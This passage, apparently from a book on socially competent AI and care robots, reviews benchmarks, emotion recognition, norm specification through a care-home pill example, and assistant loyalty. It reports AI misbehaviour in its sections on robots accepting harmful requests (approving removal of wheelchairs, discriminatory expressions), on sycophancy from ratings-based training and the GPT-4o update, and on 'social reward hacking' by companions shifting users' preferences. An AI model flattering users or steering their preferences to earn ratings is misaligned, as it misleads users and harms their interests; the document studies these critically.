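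The evidence for good role-playing is stronger than the evidence for a gap between understanding and action. Sixty of the 100 themes concern behaviour, so one would expect six out of ten if all themes came up equally often. Comments on the models' understanding were also mostly negative. Understanding and action also overlap in these themes, since those filed under understanding include whether the reply soothed the other person, which is surely a matter of action.

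*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) compared how well models understand a social situation with how well they respond to it. It used 312 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app, each ending with a tricky message such as a veiled refusal or a test of commitment. Eight models and one human expert, a graduate student with a background in psychology, analysed the message and replied to it. Three annotators scored the analyses and replies from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.0 for identifying the other person's motivation, and the expert scored 5.7. For replies, the expert scored 6.4, Gemini scored 5.9, and most other models scored at least a point below the expert.

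One student cannot represent people in general well, and the scoring rewarded the models' analyses for being longer and more detailed. To get the top mark, a reply had to take control of the conversation, which is a strange standard for a companion robot. But the same annotators scored the same models on both tasks, and the models' lead disappeared when they had to write the message. For all eight models, annotators preferred the immediate reply more often than the reply produced after a written analysis. They also preferred the expert's immediate replies, which suggests that spelling out the reasoning makes a message stiff.

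The models were better at analysing direct challenges than euphemism, irony and vagueness. This difference could matter in care, where a resident who doesn't want to be a nuisance may say "don't trouble yourself" when she needs help.

### What SocialArena leaves out

Each model in SocialArena writes one reply and gets no reaction from the other person, so the test leaves out repair, which means noticing and correcting a misunderstanding. Repair matters for SAMI, an agent at the Georgia Institute of Technology that introduces online students to one another. A paper in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues reports that SAMI's users often asked for corrections. For instance, if a student wrote that she worked in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI might record Seoul as her current location and recommend the wrong people. SocialArena also does not measure memory across sessions or the delay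 before a reply, both of which matter a lot to game players.

An Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the scenarios and did the first round of filtering. Most of the benchmark's authors work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max came second. The annotators did not know which model had written which reply, so they could not deliberately favour Qwen, but a Qwen model may be better at continuing a scene that another Qwen model began. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since.

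The filters also removed most of what makes care work hard by rejecting scenarios about serious illness, suicide, abuse or bankruptcy, although a character could still comfort someone who was anxious about a routine check-up. The annotators' guidelines included rules about how people should behave that many people would agree with, but a hospice nurse might not. They ruled out compromises that make a character look weak and cause trouble later, and warned against sympathy for someone who has cheated or stolen.

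### Boxes and dinner tables

Robots and many game characters also have to move, direct their gaze and use facial expressions. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two software agents in a virtual room with two similar boxes, one of which held money. One agent knew which one and had to help or mislead the other through speech, movement, gaze and facial expression. After ten rounds, the box nearest to the uninformed agent opened. The researchers tested 11 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, in 200 trials each. In half of the trials, they instructed the informed agent to take its partner's beliefs into account.

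That instruction made no reliable difference. Most models could not produce consistent signals, although the informed agent had been told where the money was. MiniCPM-V's agent made facial expressions in more than 70% of rounds, but its movements did not indicate any particular box. InternVL's 14-billion-parameter model did move and look towards the correct box when cooperating, but its partner, running the same model, almost completely ignored these signals. The partner scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that it always follows the signals.

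An agent that knows the answer but cannot point to it is failing at acting. The partner's failure is harder to classify, because it may have misread the signals or understood them but not moved. One model's signals improved when it was given blank images, so vision seems to cause at least some of the trouble. An earlier system that Yan helped build, with a hand-designed component for tracking beliefs, scored as high as 0.90 on the same scale, which shows that the game is playable. No people took part, and the 11 models tested were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current models.

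*S3IT* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on seating problems. An agent interviews a group of LLM-driven characters, explores a simulated house and decides where everyone should sit. One guest wants to see the television, another wants to sit with classmates, and a third has fallen out with a colleague. The full test has 70 problems. Three people solved a representative set of ten in an average of 165 minutes, and the table compares their scores out of 100 with the best model's scores on the same ten.

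| What the seating plan had to satisfy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes about the place (window, kitchen, television) | 36.3 | 90.6 |
| Wishes about company and conversation | 51.0 | 77.9 |
| Keeping apart people in conflict | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| Overall | 41.4 | 84.7 |

Sun and colleagues then gave three models a perfect description of the room in place of what they had gathered by exploring. On the 70 problems, Gemini's overall score rose from 47.8 to 74.8 and that of OpenAI's o3 from 43.1 to 79.8. The models could decide who should sit where, but they had not worked out where the windows were while exploring. The characters also stated their wishes when asked, which many real dinner guests do not do.

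Where a system is most likely to fail therefore depends on the task. In written conversation, the weak point is often the reply. In a physical room, a model may make a mistake before it reaches any social question, and training it to be more tactful won't fix that mistake.

### Reading feelings from faces and voices

Many companion robots, including Realbotix's Echo, are supposed to recognise how their users feel. A typical system measures the position of the eyebrows and mouth, or the pitch, loudness and speed of a voice, and assigns a label such as "angry" or "sad". This works only if people who feel the same way look or sound like each other and unlike people who feel differently.

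Developers usually train emotion-recognition systems on recordings of actors, or on photographs that other people have labelled. A reported accuracy of 90% then means that the software agrees with the labels 90% of the time, and nobody may have asked the people in the photographs what they felt.

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued from the 1960s onwards that a few basic emotions have facial expressions that people everywhere recognise. Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found the links between expressions and emotions too weak for reading an individual's feelings. Barrett has said of the findings that angry adults scowl only about 30% of the time, and that adults also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache.

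A rough calculation shows what this does to an anger detector. Suppose that a resident is angry 10% of the time, scowls in 30% of those moments, and scowls in 5% of all other moments. Then

P(angry | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.40

Even a camera that detected every scowl would be wrong about her anger in six cases out of ten. It would also miss 70% of the times when she was angry, because she scowls in only 30% of them. The 30% comes from research, but the other two figures are invented for the example. Better cameras would not change this, because the uncertainty lies in how faces relate to feelings.

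Other researchers see more consistent patterns in facial expressions. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations across the world. The two papers can be reconciled, because expressions can follow a pattern across millions of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at a given moment. The video study also measured people's situations, which are only a clue to their feelings. Both papers give a robot's designer a reason to use context. A woman's long silence after a phone call, for example, means something different from a long silence during her favourite programme.

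Software that infers emotions from faces and voices can misread older people, the main customers for care robots. Wrinkles can look like a frown, Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, and a stroke can make one side of it droop. Someone who is hard of hearing may speak loudly without being upset. In *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*, Babak Taati and colleagues (2019) tested software that locates the eyes, mouth and other points on a face, a step that emotion labelling depends on. It was less accurate for older people with dementia than for healthy people of similar age. Accuracy measured on young volunteers is therefore a poor guide to how well a system will work in a nursing home, where a wrong label can set off a needless distress alert.

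A robot can often ask people how they feel, but this doesn't work with those who can no longer describe it. To judge whether patients with advanced dementia are in pain, nurses look at their faces, but they also consider breathing, sounds, body language and whether the patient can be comforted. They usually also know how the patient looked the day before.

### Robots that accept harmful requests

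*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem et al., 2025) tested the decisions several LLMs made for a robot. Some tests described a person by traits such as religion, nationality or disability and asked how the robot should treat them. One model's answer was that the robot should show disgust on its face towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. Other answers described mute people, but not able-bodied people, as untrustworthy.

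Other tests had models assess whether a robot could acceptably carry out particular tasks. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm, and the models overwhelmingly accepted an instruction to take a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, away from its user. A flat ban on removing mobility aids would also be wrong, since a resident who has just got into bed may want her wheelchair out of the way. A socially competent robot has to take into account who is asking, what the user wants and whether she can get the chair back, because a mistake could leave her stranded.

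No robot moved in these tests, and a real product may have guardrails or be physically unable to take anything. The models were also from 2024 or earlier. Later work suggests progress but is not conclusive. In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues (2025) gave models written rules of conduct and tested them on dangerous situations drawn partly from hospital injury reports. With the best set of rules, the models' judgements matched people's in 84.3% of cases.

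*Butter-Bench* (2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested how well newer LLMs could control a robot vacuum cleaner on errands such as delivering butter to someone in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people operating the same robot averaged 95%. The models struggled most with planning routes and understanding the people involved. Butter-Bench measures helpfulness, so it cannot show whether these models would still agree to take someone's wheelchair.

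A care home would need far higher rates than any of these. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day.

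## Why acceptable social behaviour is hard to specify

Before a developer can train or test a robot for acceptable behaviour, someone has to specify what counts as acceptable. This is harder than writing down the right answers in arithmetic, because the right behaviour can depend on facts that nobody thought to mention, even in a task as routine as handing out a pill.

### A refused pill

Suppose a care robot brings Margaret, a care-home resident with mild dementia, her evening pill. She says she doesn't want it, and adds: "Don't tell my daughter." Most carers would recognise at least four social norms here, meaning shared expectations about how to behave in a given setting, role and relationship:

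- Confidentiality: keep her refusal private.
- Autonomy: accept her decision and stop asking.
- Safety: find out why she is refusing, offer the pill again later and tell a nurse.
- Obedience: do as instructed. But Margaret wants silence, the care home may want a report of every missed dose, and the daughter may have asked for a phone call. (The next section deals with whose instructions count.)

Which of these should prevail depends partly on the drug. If the pill is a statin, which lowers cholesterol, missing one does next to no harm, and it would make no sense to phone anyone about it at night. If it is an epilepsy drug, one missed dose can bring on a seizure, so a nurse has to know this evening. If it is a diuretic, which makes the body pass more water, Margaret may be refusing it because she doesn't want to be up all night. In that case her objection is reasonable, and the robot could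 help most by asking the nurse about moving the pill to the morning.

It also depends on whether Margaret has capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, she has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her choice. Neither a diagnosis of dementia nor an unwise choice is enough to show that she lacks it. Margaret may be able to decide about a statin but not about a change of treatment. She may also be able to make a decision at noon that she can't make at eight in the evening, because many people with dementia become more confused by then.

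The resident's earlier agreements also matter. If she agreed when she moved in that nurses would see a record of missed doses, the robot breaks no confidence by telling the nurse. If she once asked the home to send her daughter a weekly summary, the robot has to find out whether tonight's request covers one pill or all future summaries.

In many versions of the case, the robot could reasonably tell Margaret that it won't ring her daughter but that the nurse will see she skipped the pill, and then ask what is wrong with the pill. This respects most of what the four norms protect. In some versions it would still be wrong. If Margaret cannot understand the decision and her daughter has legal authority to make it for her, the daughter may need to know.

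### Why a list of rules runs out

According to a well-known argument, a designer could never finish listing all these versions. Norms depend on context, conflict with one another, vary between cultures and people, and often go unnoticed until someone breaks them, so any finite list will give the wrong instruction, or none, in some situation. All four claims about norms are true to some extent, but they do not support the conclusion equally well.

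Acceptable behaviour depends on context. Mathur and colleagues point out that people expect silence in a library and yelling at a hockey match. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) describes someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when one is clean and two contain old coffee. A person about to have a drink wants the clean mug, while a person washing up probably wants the dirty ones. But a rule can account for context by including a condition, such as "when serving, choose clean items". Abrams and colleagues wrote seven such norms and two priority rules, checked sample scenes with human participants, and used a program to generate 9,000 more scenes from the 51 that passed.

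Context makes a list of social rules unworkable only if the relevant conditions keep multiplying. Twenty yes-or-no facts (is the drug urgent, is the patient confused, is there a visitor in the room) give 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations. The list could be far shorter, because most of these facts are irrelevant most of the time. But nobody can guarantee that a twenty-first fact, such as yesterday's pill having made the patient sick, will never matter.

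A list can resolve some conflicts by ranking norms. In the mug study, for example, one priority rule puts clearing up hazards, such as broken glass, ahead of cleaning dirty items. No fixed ranking works in Margaret's case. If safety always comes first, the robot reports a skipped statin against her wishes, and if confidentiality always comes first, it conceals a missed seizure drug. The robot has to estimate how much safety and confidentiality each matter that evening.

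People don't always resolve such cases the same way, either. Abrams and colleagues asked 210 people which object a speaker meant in scenes like the one with the mugs. They kept only scenes in which the expected object was the most common choice or tied for it, yet the share of answers that picked that object alone ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm. It was lowest for a conflict between norms in a library. Many other participants chose the expected object along with others, so the norm did influence them. Still, a programmer who allows only one correct answer for each scene will reject many reasonable answers.

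Variation between cultures and people is a weaker reason to give up on lists of acceptable behaviour. Some daughters expect to hear about every pill a parent misses, while others would consider it none of their business. Pan and colleagues add that expectations change over time, so behaviour that people accept from an AI system today may offend them later. These differences and changes rule out one permanent list for everybody, but a care home could ask each resident what they want, keep a separate list for each and update it.

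Asking people about their norms works only for questions that someone thinks to ask, so unnoticed norms are the most serious problem. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes sending students home to behave like lodgers in their own families. They were polite and formal, and spoke only when spoken to. Their relatives were bewildered or angry, and some asked whether the student was ill. Few families could have told a robot's designer beforehand that excessive politeness from a relative would alarm them. Parents teach many norms outright, so people don't learn them only through breaches. Designers can also add to a list of norms after each breach, as hospitals add procedures after accidents, but only after someone has suffered from the omission.

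The argument shows that lists remain incomplete, but they can still be useful. Human carers work from incomplete codes too. A nurse's professional code requires her to keep confidences and to act when someone is at risk, but it has no separate rules for statins and diuretics. She fills the gaps with training, advice from colleagues and her own judgement. If that is good enough for a nurse, it seems unfair to demand a complete specification for a robot.

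This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a complete specification, but it makes acceptable behaviour depend on the quality of the robot's judgement. A nurse who judges badly can lose her licence, and her colleagues may notice her habits before then. Her mistakes also affect only her own patients, whereas one model may serve hundreds of care homes and make the same mistake in all of them.

### Written rules and written principles

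Rules are the oldest way of specifying social behaviour for machines, and Mathur and colleagues found that early research on social agents relied mainly on them. A programmer writes a condition and an action, and ordinary software performs the action when the condition is met. For example, if nobody has confirmed Margaret's dose by half past eight, the software alerts the nurse.

Rules work best where sensors can reliably recognise the situation and a mistake would have serious consequences. The software behaves the same way every night, an inspector can read the rule, and a resident cannot persuade the software not to send the alert. Laws and product standards, which a later section covers, rely on rules for similar reasons.

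Rules typically fail when their condition is met in a case where they serve no purpose. If a robot alerts the nurse whenever a pill isn't recorded, it may do so when a patient took the pill at dinner and nobody recorded it. After twenty false alerts like that, the nurse stops reading them. Some rules also contain a word that looks simple but is difficult to apply. To report every refusal, for example, a robot needs a way to determine whether "not just now, dear" is a refusal.

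A developer can instead write principles that explain in ordinary language what matters and why, and leave the model to apply them. A principle might be to respect residents' choices but involve a nurse when a choice could cause serious harm. The developer can put the principles in the model's context or use them in training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles. A model then compared pairs of answers using such principles, and the researchers used its choices as a training signal.

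Principles are most useful in cases that nobody foresaw. There may be no rule about a diuretic at bedtime, but a model that understands why residents' choices matter could infer that Margaret's refusal is worth passing on as a request. Nurses and relatives can also read the principles and object to them. Principles typically fail when the model doesn't apply them because nothing in the task brings them up, even though it could explain them well if asked.

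### Norms that nobody mentions

Two benchmarks test whether models apply norms in physical settings. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person video clips. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The model has to choose the most appropriate next action and the best reason for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested, got both right in 53.7% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%.

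The human score is probably slightly too high, because two people had to confirm each answer and the researchers settled disagreements. All the annotators were from the United States, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. The error analysis may stay relevant longer than the scores. In a sample of 100 tasks, more than 70% of the models' errors came from faulty reasoning about norms, and less than 25% from misperceiving the scene.

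EgoNormia tells the model to look for the most appropriate action, but a resident who sends a robot to fetch something will not add that it should behave appropriately. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) leaves out that instruction. In each of its 550 simulated scenes, a robot has an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road, and can reach it with or without breaking a norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro saw each scene from the robot's position and planned its actions. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but kept to the norm in only 24.7%.

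The researchers then repeated the same scenes with hints. The table gives the percentage of trials, averaged over the three models.

| What the model was told about norms | Kept the norm | Kept the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.7 | 20.3 |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| The exact rule | 63.8 | 50.6 |

Compliance with the norm of staying out of private rooms rose from 0.7% with no hint to 71.3% with the exact rule, so the models were evidently able to keep out but rarely did so unprompted. Without hints, they never washed the dishes they had used, though this may reflect a literal reading of the stated goal as much as bad manners. Stating the rule also increased failures in which a model sacrificed either the goal or the norm to satisfy the other, from 6.8% of trials to 21.9%, although every scene had a solution that satisfied both.

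Further trials with Gemini 3 Pro suggest why broad principles help so little. When software searched a bank of 150,000 entries on social norms and gave the model the five that seemed closest, compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. It rose to 67.1% when the model instead received a written description of the relevant people and objects, with no mention of any norm. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble spotting which visible details matter than knowing norms in general.

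That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the descriptions because their writers had already picked out the details that mattered, and nobody independently checked whether the five retrieved norms suited the scene. Retrieval worked better in EgoNormia, where the software retrieved similar scenes with their answers. This raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while randomly chosen scenes raised it to 41.3%. Worked examples may therefore help a model more than general maxims, although the two benchmarks used different models and tasks.

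The NormAct scenes are simulated and short, and some of the norms, such as crossing at a crosswalk, are close to being laws. Even so, the results suggest that telling a care robot to "protect residents' privacy" may not be enough. It is better to test the robot by having Margaret's daughter walk in during the medicine round, without mentioning privacy to the robot, and seeing what it says.

### Learning from ratings

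People can often tell which of two replies is better even when they cannot write down the norm. Garfinkel's families, for instance, knew at once that something was wrong. Learning from human ratings uses this ability. Raters compare pairs of replies. Developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the raters' choices, then train the LLM to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This can teach the LLM tone and timing that no rule book covers. Its typical failure is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.

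A simplified example shows how this can happen. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Elo formula from the previous section on a different scale. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, then

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Now suppose a man asks whether he was right to shout at his brother. A flattering reply tells him he was, and a candid one tells him that his brother had a point. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer the flattering reply. All the numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real product. The gap between the two scores is then

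r_flattering − r_candid = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

In the next stage, the developer trains the LLM to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The size of the penalty is β multiplied by the divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the replies have shifted. The mathematically best solution is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

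Suppose the model originally gave each reply half the time, and β is 0.1. The odds of flattery to candour rise from 1 to e^(0.405/0.1), or 1.5¹⁰, which is about 58. The model now flatters the man about 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred candour.

The size of the penalty makes a large difference. With β at 1, the model would flatter 60% of the time, matching the raters, and with β at 0.2 it would do so 88% of the time. A small β can amplify even a slight preference. If only 52% of raters preferred flattery, a β of 0.1 would still produce it 69% of the time. Real training is less predictable, because a model can write countless different replies, reward models are imperfect, and developers may stop before reaching the best solution. The formula also isn't biased towards flattery. If 60% of raters preferred candour, a β of 0.1 would make the model candid 98% of the time.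 A lot therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic and praised almost anything. The BBC's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Tom Gerken, 2025) reported one user's claim that the model had applauded their decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began removing the update three days after its release.

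In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway, and none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings-based reward contributed, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which a modest preference for praise has large effects when the forces counteracting it are weak.

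### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models affirm what users have done or plan to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In an example quoted by The Decoder, a visitor had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable".

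Reddit users have no special authority on manners, but the result held up when the researchers used paid online workers as the standard instead. The percentages come from an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, and may not apply to the assistants people use now. The effects of flattery on people depend less on which model wrote it. Cheng and colleagues tested those effects in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

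In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers set one version of the chatbot to affirm the user's actions and another to disapprove of them. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the affirming version rated themselves more "in the right", by about one point on a scale from 1 to 7, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point lower. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given affirming advice.

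Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. A developer who selected replies by these ratings would favour those that made people less willing to apologise. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair, and in one experiment those who thought their adviser more objective were more strongly affected.

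The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. The researchers found that people tended to read supposedly neutral replies as approval. In the conversations about real conflicts, some participants may also have been in the right, and persuading them to apologise would not be an improvement. The outcomes were mostly intentions reported immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised to the brothers and flatmates involved.

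The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. The other person does not get to rate the reply. Margaret would probably give the robot a good rating for saying "Of course, it will be our secret", but her daughter and the nurse would not be asked to rate it.

Developers can prevent ratings from influencing some decisions. A fixed rule could determine who is told about a missed dose of seizure medication, and written principles could guide the conversation about why Margaret doesn't want it. Ratings could then be limited to how the robot speaks, such as its pace and how often it jokes. Making a sycophantic robot sound less friendly would not be enough. When Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of the replies, a cool, machine-like tone did not reduce the effect of their content.

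### When the relationship changes the ratings

A robot that talks to someone every day for years may change the preferences it is meant to learn, which this account has so far treated as fixed. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have to take this into account. It defines "socioaffective alignment" as making an AI system serve human goals while allowing for the social and emotional influence that the system and its user have on each other.

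In simplified notation, let θₜ be the user's preferences in week t and aₜ what the agent does that week. Ordinary training assumes that θ stays the same and looks for the behaviour with the highest rating R(a, θ). In a lasting relationship, next week's preferences depend partly on this week's behaviour:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

An agent can then earn higher ratings either by behaving better by the user's existing standards or by shifting those standards towards what it already does. Kirk and colleagues add that the relationship also affects how users perceive the agent's behaviour, so a user who is fond of the agent may give a good rating to a reply she would have criticised from a stranger.

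Suppose, again with invented figures, that a year of agreeable conversation raises the share of comparisons in which a user prefers flattery from 60% to 75%. The reward gap grows from ln 1.5, or 0.41, to ln 3, or 1.10. New ratings would show a more satisfied user and would push the next version of the agent further towards flattery, even if nobody intended this.

Kirk and colleagues call such effects "social reward hacking", by analogy with a standard problem in AI safety. A cleaning robot that earns points for each mess it removes might learn to knock over vases. Similarly, a companion might use social and emotional cues to obtain long conversations or good ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. (A later section examines the tactics that some companion apps use to keep people talking.)

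Some changes of preference are legitimate. A good physiotherapist may get a patient to enjoy walks he used to dread, and friends pick up each other's tastes in music. A companion robot that leads exercise sessions must influence people to be of much use. Kirk and colleagues accept that legitimate change is hard to distinguish from undue influence, and they describe the dilemmas this creates within one person's life. Should an agent satisfy the user's present wishes or challenge them for the sake of her future self? How can she make her own choices when the agent helps shape what she wants? How should the comfort she gets from it be weighed against her need for other people?

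Their paper is an argument without an experiment. The sycophancy study covered only single conversations, and little research has measured how much years with a social agent change a person's standards. But the assumption that preferences stay fixed is no better supported, and it becomes less plausible as agents remember more about their users.

It is unclear which of Margaret's wishes should count. After two years with the robot, she may rate it highly because it never nags her about pills. The robot cannot have influenced what she agreed to when she moved in, but she is entitled to change her mind, and a robot that always held her to that agreement would fail her in another way. A nurse could ask her again from time to time, in the morning and with the robot out of the room.

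## Loyalty: whom a personal assistant serves

Whom the care robot should tell about Margaret's refused pill depends partly on whom it works for. A principal is a person or organisation that an agent acts for, and loyalty means acting in a principal's interests within the limits of what the agent owes other people. Margaret is the principal in her own care. The care home can set rules for its medicine records, as it does for its nurses, but the daughter can give instructions only if Margaret or the law has authorised her.

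The same question comes up more often with personal assistants, because they increasingly read and answer their users' messages. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a study of assistants that manage an inbox, includes a case in which a buyer offers 70% of the asking price for something the user is selling. Suppose it is a sofa advertised at £200, so the offer is £140. If the seller has said "take the first offer", an obedient assistant accepts, even if someone else has just offered £190. If the buyer asks whether the seller is in a hurry, an assistant that tries to help everyone tells him that she has to move out by Friday. A neutral assistant proposes the midpoint, £170. A loyal assistant doesn't tell the buyer about her deadline, and it tells her about both offers and lets her choose. It still answers truthfully if the buyer asks whether the frame is cracked, because loyalty to the seller does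 not justify cheating him.

The deadline also shows that loyalty requires more than protecting private data. A moving date is not sensitive in the way a diagnosis is, so a filter for medical or financial details would let it through. *Loyal Agents* (2026) therefore studies assistants facing an opponent who looks for any fact he can use against the principal.

### The other parties

Iason Gabriel and colleagues surveyed the ethics of personal assistants in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). In later work, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling described alignment as involving four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. They count it as a failure of alignment when a system advances its developer's interests at the user's expense.

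Advertisers and employers complicate this further, because an advertiser pays for the user's attention and an employer may pay for the assistant itself. *Trilemma* (2026) uses a fictional company where an assistant can read everything an employee can read, including her private messages, and posts under her name, so her colleagues may think they are talking to her. If the messages show that she is looking for another job, her employer might want that information. A contract can make the employer the principal, but she needs to know that before she confides in the assistant.

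A personal assistant can affect people who never interact with it. A user's inbox may contain a friend's account of her miscarriage, which she agreed to share only with the user. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests whether models protect this kind of information about people other than the user.

### Should assistants owe the duties of a doctor or lawyer?

A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests first within a particular relationship, as a lawyer must for a client. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that assistants designed to seem like trusted advisers should meet the same standard, which the law does not currently require of them. To the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer or a car, Erickson replies that the duty can fall on the companies that make and run the assistant. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, also places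 it there and gives the more detailed argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider has continuing control over matters central to the user's welfare. It decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and can change any of these.
2. Users cannot adequately protect themselves. They cannot inspect the training or check whose interests a reply serves.
3. Users come to rely on the provider as they confide in the assistant and it adapts to them.
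4. By designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for its users, the provider implicitly undertakes to act in their interests, whatever its terms of service say.
5. Anyone who gives such an undertaking, and on whom the other person reasonably relies, is a fiduciary.

The provider would then owe its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Care includes looking for harms that users cannot see, such as a gradual change over months of conversation. Good faith limits why the provider may alter the assistant, and candour requires the provider to tell users about important changes.

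Lange's argument depends heavily on the implied undertaking, because Lange accepts that control alone is not enough. Employers have great power over their employees' welfare, yet they are not generally their fiduciaries. But friendliness is weak evidence of a promise, since guests do not expect even an attentive hotel receptionist to recommend a cheaper hotel. Lange responds by looking at what the assistant is for, how much it invites people to disclose and how long they are meant to use it. These criteria work well in extreme cases. Someone who has asked for two recipes has little claim to loyalty, while someone who has discussed her marriage with a companion app every night for a year has a much better one. A court would still have to decide where to draw the line, because Lange treats fiduciary status as all or nothing.

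The way the provider makes money is a more practical obstacle. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) raised this objection to an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. A company that earns more when people stay longer has an interest that can conflict with theirs, and calling it a fiduciary does not remove that interest. Khan and Pozen also worried that the label could displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people use over long periods, and by borrowing a rule from fiduciary law. Under that rule, a fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if possible, otherwise prevent it from influencing decisions, and stop the activity if neither is possible.

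Under that rule, a provider may still make a profit, but it could be disloyal without harming anyone. For example, a trustee who invests a client's money in her own business breaches her duty even if the investment does well. Lange proposes separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design and train the assistant, and having outsiders review the training. He admits that separation is harder here than in finance, where an adviser's commission is distinct from her advice, because the assistant itself may be trained to increase engagement.

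He also distinguishes between the measures a company might train on. Satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to users' interests, so relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyalty if the company knows the ratings are misleading and does nothing because fixing the problem would reduce engagement. By that standard, OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o looks more like a failure of care than disloyalty, since the company withdrew it within days.

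Conflicts within a household are harder to fit into the argument. Suppose a couple share a kitchen speaker. The wife asks it to find a divorce lawyer, and the next day the husband asks what she has been doing. A human lawyer can refuse to act for both of them, but the speaker already serves both. Separate memories would help if the speaker could reliably tell voices apart, though some facts, such as a child's hospital appointment, concern both parents. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. *PiSAs* (2026), which tests systems with several users, suggests that keeping users' information separate is difficult. In its tasks based on the project-tracking tool Jira, private details attached to the work leaked at a rate of 82.9%.

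Duties to third parties are less of a problem, because human fiduciaries have them too. A lawyer must not lie to a court for a client, and doctors have to report certain infectious diseases. Erickson would likewise let an assistant refuse seriously illegal or unethical requests. But lawyers and doctors have spent generations working out when other duties override confidentiality, and an assistant that learns from an email that its user plans to drive after drinking has no comparable body of cases to draw on.

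### Advertising in assistants

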